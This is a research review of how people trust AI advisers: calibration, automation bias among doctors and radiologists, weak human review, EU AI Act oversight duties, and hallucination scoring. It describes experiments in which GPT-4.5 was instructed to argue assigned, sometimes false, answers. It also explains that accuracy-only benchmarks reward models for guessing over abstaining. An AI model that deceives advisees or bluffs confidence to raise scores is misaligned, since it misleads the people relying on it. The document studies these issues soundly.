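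Qin and colleagues found that people prefer AI where they think it is more capable, but that this belief isn't enough when they also want personal treatment. The belief can be wrong, and neither average shows whether people chose the better adviser. Zehnle and colleagues had no information on relative performance for 275 of their 440 effects. In the other 165, the average was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when it was equal and −0.11 when it was better. People responded to performance in the right direction, but they showed no preference for the AI even when it was better.

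Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that the evidence supports neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general appreciation of them. He also warns that researchers can judge calibration only by comparing how much people use a system with evidence of how much they should rely on it. The simplest way to do this is to vary the machine's accuracy and see whether people notice.

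### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

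Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed to lie. For the first four questions, the assigned answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation ("feedback" in the table below), and others never did.

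The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and participants | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students, those who had conversations | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: the same | No | 38% | – | 48% |
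| 4: 140 adults with an AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: 123 adults with a human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. People who got feedback followed the always-wrong adviser much less than the always-right one, but the adviser's record made no difference to people who got none. Experiment 3 confirmed this with a stricter test, in which Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Without feedback, slightly more people followed the always-wrong adviser than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but these two groups had only 97 people in total and the difference could easily be chance.

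The fifth question in Experiment 3 was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer, and everyone who followed it gave up a correct one, including the 67% who followed the previously reliable adviser.

They had good reason to side with the adviser, though. By then they had learned from the feedback that the adviser was right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. To avoid the error, they would have needed a reason to doubt that particular answer, which a track record can't provide.

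The 21% who followed the always-wrong adviser are harder to excuse. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. So when the adviser disagreed with participants, they should have become more confident in their own answer. In Experiment 1, where they were unsure of that answer, 61% switched, although they rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

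People without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when its answer was true, but 48% when it was false. Yet people who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical of the AI on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Similarly, a customer may reject a travel app's strange recommendation without trusting the next one any less.

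Conversation made the AI more persuasive, but people could learn from feedback without it. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. Far fewer of them gave in, but when given feedback, they still followed the always-right adviser more often than the always-wrong one (25% compared with 6%).

### People as advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online, some of whom advised the others. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five questions, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly.

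A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, participants followed an always-right AI more often than a half-right one (90% against 55%), while the difference for human advisers was small and could be due to chance. This partly matches the 2015 result, since errors again reduced trust in a machine more than trust in a person. But participants followed even the half-right AI about as often as the always-right human. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see software as more consistent, and therefore treat its past performance as a better guide to its future performance.

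Another possible explanation is that the human advisers argued poorly. They were ordinary participants, not experts, and they argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One of them claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may not give an adviser much credit for a right answer supported by a terrible reason. So the experiment doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot more than their doctor.

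The AI was also persuasive before it had built up a good record. On the first question, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, which left little room for improvement. In these experiments, trust in AI mostly started high and fell when people received evidence of errors. Staff may therefore trust a new chatbot before it has proved itself, even if their organisation expects them to be wary.

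The experiments were short and artificial. Participants earned nothing for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. Nobody would keep selling a system that was always wrong, and most real errors are not deliberate attempts to persuade. Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without it comes only from students at one American university. Real users have months to find out how good a system is, and they have more at stake. But a system that is usually right gives them fewer errors to learn from, and nobody shows them the correct answer after each use.

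### Why rare failures teach too little

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. They argue that the debt grows when a system's fluency, speed and convenience replace checking, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Their perspective paper doesn't measure the debt, but simple arithmetic shows how it could arise.

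Suppose an assistant saves its user ten minutes each time, but once in 1,000 uses makes an error that wastes 500 hours of her time. On average she loses a net 20 minutes per use, so she would be better off without it. Among people who use it 200 times a year, about 82% will get through the first year without an error, so they will have had only good experiences with a tool that wastes time on average. It takes 693 uses, or about three and a half years, before half of them have experienced the error.

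Careful reasoning would help her only a little. After 200 uses without a failure, she can rule out failure rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but the true rate is one-fifteenth of that. She would need many more uses to learn from her own experience whether the assistant fails once in 100 uses or once in 10,000.

Satisfied users also tend to check less, so they find fewer errors. If 4% of a system's answers are wrong, a user who checks half of the answers finds two errors per 100 answers, but if she later checks only a tenth, she finds 0.4. Unless she accounts for checking less, she will think the system has become five times as reliable. By then she may rely on it for decisions she would once have checked.

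People who notice a machine's errors don't necessarily trust it less. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots. About two-thirds of the users had encountered such answers. Asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues interpret the responses as evidence that people adjust their trust to the context. One participant, for example, trusted a chatbot completely when mistakes didn't matter and 70–80% when they did, but only 11% described adjusting their trust in this way. Unchanged trust could mean either that people already expected such errors or that they had learned nothing from them. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of their trust, which may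 not match how they act. Jones and colleagues' participants often followed advisers they rated as unreliable.

### Does one system's failure count against others?

People with little experience of a system may judge it by what they have heard about other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Transference*, using failures of AI in government. People expected more trouble from an algorithm after learning of a different algorithm's mistake than they expected from an official after learning of a different official's mistake. The researchers think this is because people see AI systems as more alike than humans are.

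Whether that is a mistake depends on what the systems share. If two agencies bought the same program, a failure at one is strong evidence about the program at the other, probably stronger than one clerk's error is about another clerk. If the systems share only the label "AI", one system's failure is weak evidence about the other. A claimant who hears that an algorithm miscalculated benefits has good reason to question that algorithm's other calculations, but hardly any reason to distrust a program that reads X-rays. Distrust that broad lacks the specificity that Lee and See asked for.

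Distrust that spreads from one system to others can also weaken the incentive to build good systems. An agency that tests its software carefully will still lose some public trust when another agency's software fails, while an agency that doesn't test will bear only part of the distrust its failures cause. Better labels could help if they identified which systems share a supplier or an underlying model, because people could then better judge how much one system's failure should lower their trust in another.

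### What can people be taught?

Telling people about a system's weaknesses before they use it seems to achieve little. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The AI gave each lesion a melanoma score and a reliability score, and highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. Before starting, one group saw no examples, while three others saw confident assessments, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the result. The tenth of participants who most accurately estimated how good the assessments were could earn a bonus.

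The examples alone made no reliable difference to how well people's trust matched the system's performance. Compared with no examples, the warning about rotated and blurred images had a small effect on ratings of individual cases, but only in some of the analyses. The warning had no clear effect on trust in the system as a whole after allowing for differences between participants. People also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases.

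For ratings of individual cases, the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in their calibration, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the assessments were. But part of the effect may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone reports about 70% trust whatever they see, people whose cases happen to have an accuracy near 70% will look well calibrated and the others won't. Like the students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' study, the participants never learned which answers were right, in their case which lesions were cancerous, so practice was unlikely to teach them much.

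Schools can teach calibrated trust at greater length than a single introduction screen allows. Haritz and colleagues propose making it an explicit goal of teaching about machine learning. In their example, pupils sort animal picture cards by visible features, draw their rules as a decision tree, and then write the tree as a program. At each stage they use something ready-made, modify it and then create their own. The pupils would also examine the training data and explain where errors come from, so that they could later predict when a similar system might fail.

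Current lessons seldom go that far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities in which almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning (training a program on labelled examples) were at the levels that show pupils the least of the algorithm, such as pressing a button or running a finished model. Only two entries involved open-ended creation. In another review, of 133 activities, about 3% considered both how an algorithm works and how it affects society.

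The proposal is sensible, but it has no classroom results yet. Knowing a subject may also protect people less than teachers hope. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who thought they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better at it. A fair test of a course would give pupils several systems of different quality and measure whether they follow the good ones more than the bad ones. A course that made pupils distrust every system equally would fail that test, even if they sounded more critical afterwards.

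The best-supported way to teach people which machines to trust is prompt feedback on whether the machine was right, but ordinary life often doesn't provide it. Someone who follows an AI's career advice may wait years for the result, and even then she won't know how much the advice contributed. Irlenbusch notes that information improves calibration only when it helps people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones or see a system's limits, and a vague or late result does neither.

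An employer can create feedback by mixing cases whose answers it already knows into the work and telling staff the result straight away. A private user can check a random sample of answers against a source she trusts. Even 20 checks will usually expose a system that is wrong 20% of the time, because the chance of finding no errors is only 1%. But if the system fails once in 1,000 uses, 20 checks will find nothing 98% of the time. An organisation would have to stage failures that rare, as airlines do when they make pilots practise engine failures in a simulator.

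## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

Organisations that use a fallible machine often leave the final decision to a person. A radiologist signs the report, a caseworker approves the benefits decision, and a loan officer can overrule the credit score. This protects people only if the reviewer overrides the machine's errors and leaves nearly all its correct decisions alone. In experiments, people who see a machine's advice usually decide better than people who don't. But when the machine is more accurate than the person, the two together tend to decide worse than the machine alone.

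### How automation bias works

Automation bias begins when a reviewer sees a machine's recommendation and, because part of the work seems already done, checks fewer of the details she would need to form her own view. If she finds evidence against the recommendation, she may give it too little weight, for example by dismissing a shadow on a scan because the program marked the scan clear. She may also feel that an error would be more the machine's fault than hers, which gives her less reason to check the next case.

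In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simple flight simulation an automated aid. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, although people without it usually noticed them on the instruments. Those with the aid also followed wrong advice that reliable instruments contradicted. In a later experiment, the same psychologists told some participants they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer such errors. People therefore seem to check better when they feel responsible for the result.

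Specialists are susceptible too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors. The last column of the table applies the radiologists' success rates to those 40 mammograms.

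| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors in 40 scans at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than if they had accepted every suggestion from the machine, which was wrong 30% of the time. They also rejected nearly a fifth of its correct suggestions. If they had kept the same habits with a machine that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have made about 20 errors per 100 scans, compared with the machine's 5. They rated scans on a scale with several categories, so some of these errors may have mattered little to the patient.

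Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes the reviewer's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch for failures and handle the most difficult interventions. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for much more than half an hour when hardly anything happens. If the machine then fails, the operator must take over a process they haven't been following, using skills they seldom practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

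Bainbridge also pointed out that an organisation installs a machine because it decides better than people, and then asks a person to judge whether it has decided well. She called this an impossible task. That is too strong for many uses of AI, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A clerk can see in seconds that a program has misread a date of birth. But her description fits a credit score well, since the loan officer has no correct score to compare it with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

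### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

A study can compare a person who has AI advice with a person working alone, or with the better of the person and the AI, each working alone. Researchers call an improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and an improvement over the better of the two "synergy". A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis can reasonably ask only whether AI helps its doctors. An agency that presents human review as a safeguard for an automatic system needs to know whether decisions are better with the reviewer than with the system alone.

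Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have twice pooled experiments on both questions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered only generative AI, in 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. The figures below are Hedges' g, a standardised difference like Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. Positive values favour the combination of human and AI.

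| Compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 (370 effects) | 0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| The better of the human and the AI | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |

The 2026 figures imply that a randomly drawn result from the combination would beat one from the human alone about 65% of the time, and one from the better of the human and the AI about 40% of the time. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because in a small experiment the human or the AI may come out ahead by luck. But with 50 people in each group, this would account for a gap of less than 0.1.

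The 2024 analysis also divided the experiments by whether the human or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both when the human was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied, so the negative result is fairly direct evidence about human review. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

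An organisation that compared its hotel reviewers only with people working alone would report a gain of 14 points and not discover that the machine alone would have scored 4 points higher. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This seems plausible, and it's bad news for human review because organisations tend to automate tasks the machine does better. Doctors can show the same weakness. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, even though the model did well by itself.

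In the newer analysis, AI agents found the papers, judged them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its figure for synergy comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, but it remains negative and agrees with the analysis that people did by hand. Neither average weights errors by the harm they do, so a reviewer who lowers accuracy might still be worth having if she catches the most harmful ones.

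In exploratory comparisons, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. In a related arrangement, the Swedish breast-screening trial used the AI's score to decide whether one radiologist or two read a scan. Experiments that randomly assign people to divided or shared work would show whether the division itself helps.

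Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind it included conditions with feedback, in which people found out the correct answers. In their reanalysis, conditions with explanations but no feedback showed clear losses (g = −0.31). Conditions with both tended towards gains (g = 0.30), but the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the contrast.

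The finding fits the evidence that people need feedback to tell good advisers from bad ones. But it is less reassuring about actual reviewers, because a caseworker rarely learns whether a claim she approved was valid. The experiments without feedback may therefore resemble her job more closely than those with it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues' 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's errors. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and the other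 half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the group with flawed advice must have got about 62% of the other three right. So the errors misled many of the participating doctors, but most of the time these doctors still reached the right diagnosis.

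The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. Qazi and colleagues also didn't test how the doctors would have responded to the same wrong advice from a human colleague. A wrong but well-argued diagnosis may mislead people whoever proposes it. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that a course on AI's limitations is enough to make a doctor a reliable check on AI.

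A second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. All 72 doctors, who also had AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

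This is a useful gain, but other machines helped catch the errors. Three other models may easily notice a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but be much worse at noticing one that ChatGPT makes naturally, if they would make the same mistake. The trial also tested the two kinds of cue together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial in real consultations. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and the analysis did not test what doctors did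 when the chatbot was wrong.

### How to count a reviewer's mistakes

To judge whether a remedy works, researchers must decide what counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found three views of this in their 22 studies. Under the traditional view, researchers compare the final decision with the advice, so accepting wrong advice is always overreliance. Under the appropriateness view, they also consider the person's initial judgment, and measure how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were right resisted wrong advice. Under the dominance view, they assess whether the AI's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful overall.

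Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Before seeing its advice, a reviewer is right in 60 of those 80 cases and in 8 of the other 20. The advice leads her to correct 15 of her mistakes and abandon 2 of her right answers. She has then accepted 14 of the AI's 20 errors, which is 70% overreliance on the traditional view. She looks much better on the appropriateness view, because she resisted the AI in 6 of the 8 cases where she was right and it was wrong. The AI's influence was clearly good on the dominance view, because it improved 15 decisions and spoiled 2.

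All three descriptions are accurate, but the traditional one matters most for a safeguard. A patient whose cancer was missed gains nothing from learning that the radiologist would have missed it without the AI too. The other two descriptions are more useful to the system's designers, because they separate errors the AI caused from errors the reviewer would have made anyway.

Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it had a negative effect and six in which it had no explicit effect, though a study can fall into more than one category. The negative group includes circumstances such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI, so the counts don't compare only remedies. Among the measures a designer could add, making people think before accepting advice and giving them a second opinion both helped. Showing the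 AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, and neither did explanations based on similar examples or on the features behind a prediction.

### Four ways to help reviewers

A reviewer who decides before seeing the machine's recommendation has to look at the evidence herself, and she leaves a record of what she would have done alone. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this along with other ways of making people think, such as a wait before the advice appeared. Together these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its software by user satisfaction might therefore remove the features that work. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, because the reviewer does the whole task herself.

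A reviewer can also find it hard to give up her first answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then gave a final answer. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong first answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams and AI together still did better than either alone, but the organisers had chosen questions on which people and machines had different weaknesses. Every team answered before seeing the suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether answering first helped.

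The wider evidence has the same problem. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided before seeing the advice, because researchers can't measure a change of mind otherwise. In most offices the recommendation comes first, so overreliance there may be worse than these experiments suggest.

A forced pause is simpler to introduce. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) made people with high trust in an AI wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before they could decide, which reduced overreliance and improved their accuracy. People with low trust who instead saw a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did no better. The participants were laypeople answering school science questions. A tired doctor who has met the same pause 40 times that day might wait for it to end without thinking about the advice.

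Explanations help most when the reviewer can check them. In the trivia matches, explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also trusted superficial signs, such as quotations, which were not the features that predicted whether the AI was right. A benefits program that writes "income exceeds the limit" gives a caseworker little to check. If it shows the payslip, the amount it read and the rule it applied, she can see whether it counted a one-off payment as monthly income. She also needs access to the whole file, because the explanation won't reveal a document that the program failed to find.

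Srinivasan and Thomason also tested help that adapts to the user's trust. Their participants were laypeople and doctors, with the doctors diagnosing simulated patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they made a decision, saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

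In the adaptive version, the AI gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. At those moments, each kind of explanation improved accuracy by up to about a fifth. Giving either kind all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one with a real language model, Llama 3.1, gave similar results. When trust was low or high and laypeople had first disagreed with the model, their final accuracy was 67.8% with adaptive help and 58.4% without it.

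The experiments were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each group. The explanations could also change people's later trust, so comparing the groups only at moments of high or low trust partly undoes the random assignment. In practice, the software would have to keep asking users how much they trust it, because attempts to infer trust from their behaviour worked poorly.

A more basic problem is that the system responds to how much people trust it, whether or not that trust is warranted. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time in the calibrated version, so someone with very high trust in it probably trusted it too much. If an AI were right 99% of the time, presenting arguments against its answers whenever users trusted it would mostly lead them away from correct decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate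 than its user. It would make more sense to intervene when users' trust doesn't match the AI's measured accuracy on the kind of case at hand.

### When the law requires a reviewer

Governments often require human review regardless of how well it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. An official can answer objections to a system's accuracy or fairness by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the agency can blame that person, who had little power over the system.

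Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve these justifications through a democratic process.

Defenders of human review reply that it fails where organisations do it badly. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. In an office, meeting these conditions also takes time. The clerk with 500 flagged files a day has less than a minute for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the office needs about ten clerks to do her job.

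The experiments partly support this reply. People improve on the AI when they have knowledge about the task that it lacks, and pauses and checkable evidence can help them. The experiments provide much less evidence about authority, because participants can usually overrule the AI freely. A caseworker who must justify every override in writing, but not every acceptance, has less freedom than they do. Green's objection still has force, because an agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to appoint a reviewer without paying for the time she needs.

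Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and border control. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

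These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act partly meets the defenders' conditions, since it requires authority and support as well as a person's presence. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and the results from Qazi and colleagues' trained doctors suggest that being aware of automation bias gives little protection against it. An organisation that mixes cases with known answers into its reviewers' work to give them feedback can also use those cases to measure how many errors they catch and how many correct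 decisions they overturn. Airport security systems similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the organisation could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 40% and 60%, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones and not so frequent that reviewers started looking for them.

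## Can a machine tell people when it is wrong?

Reviewers miss many of a machine's errors because its wrong answers look much like its right ones. A machine could warn people before they act, by stating low confidence or declining to answer, or it could admit an error after giving the answer. Suppose it is wrong in 8% of 10,000 cases, and flags 80% of its wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. A reviewer would then have 1,100 cases to examine instead of 10,000, including 640 of the 800 errors. The other 160 would probably go unnoticed, because 98% of the unflagged decisions are right, so the reviewer would have little reason to check them.

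### What a stated confidence is worth

A system that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right is poorly calibrated, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. To score a whole system, researchers usually group its answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. They call this average the expected calibration error. If the same system also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 of them right, its expected calibration error is 10 percentage points.

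A system can be perfectly calibrated and still give no useful warning of its errors. A program that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70 times in 100 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to check. Suppose another program gives 96% confidence to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 44% to the other 50, of which 22 are right. It also gets 70 right with perfect calibration, but someone who checks only the 50 low-confidence answers will find 28 of its 30 errors.

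These programs differ in discrimination, or how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination in a machine corresponds to what Lee and See called resolution in a user's trust. As with the sepsis warnings, researchers measure it with the area under the curve, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Engineers can often fix poor calibration by relabelling, such as showing 70% in place of 90%. This can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence.

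### Why language models guess

Researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for a team member's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce its explanation of such errors, which starts with how developers train language models.

A language model is first trained to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier task of sorting plausible statements into true and false. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has hardly seen them can't sort true claims from false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text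 appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that false answers are therefore not inevitable, although perfect accuracy is not possible because some questions have no available answer. Developers train models further after the imitation stage, often to reduce false answers. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

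Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. A test designer picks a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the chance that an answer is right is p, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points and should abstain. The rule has the same form as the one for overriding a machine, with the penalty in place of k.

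Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *I-CALM* how much the choice of scoring can matter. They asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about mostly obscure facts. When they simply asked for an answer, the model got about 45% right and 52% wrong. When the prompt encouraged it to abstain if unsure, it got 36% right and 20% wrong and abstained on the rest. The table shows what each version would score per 100 questions under different scoring rules.

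| Cost of a wrong answer | Asked plainly | Encouraged to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 45 | 36 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −6 | 16 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −110 | −24 |

A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the version that gives more than twice as many wrong answers. At a penalty of 3, both versions score worse than they would by leaving every question blank.

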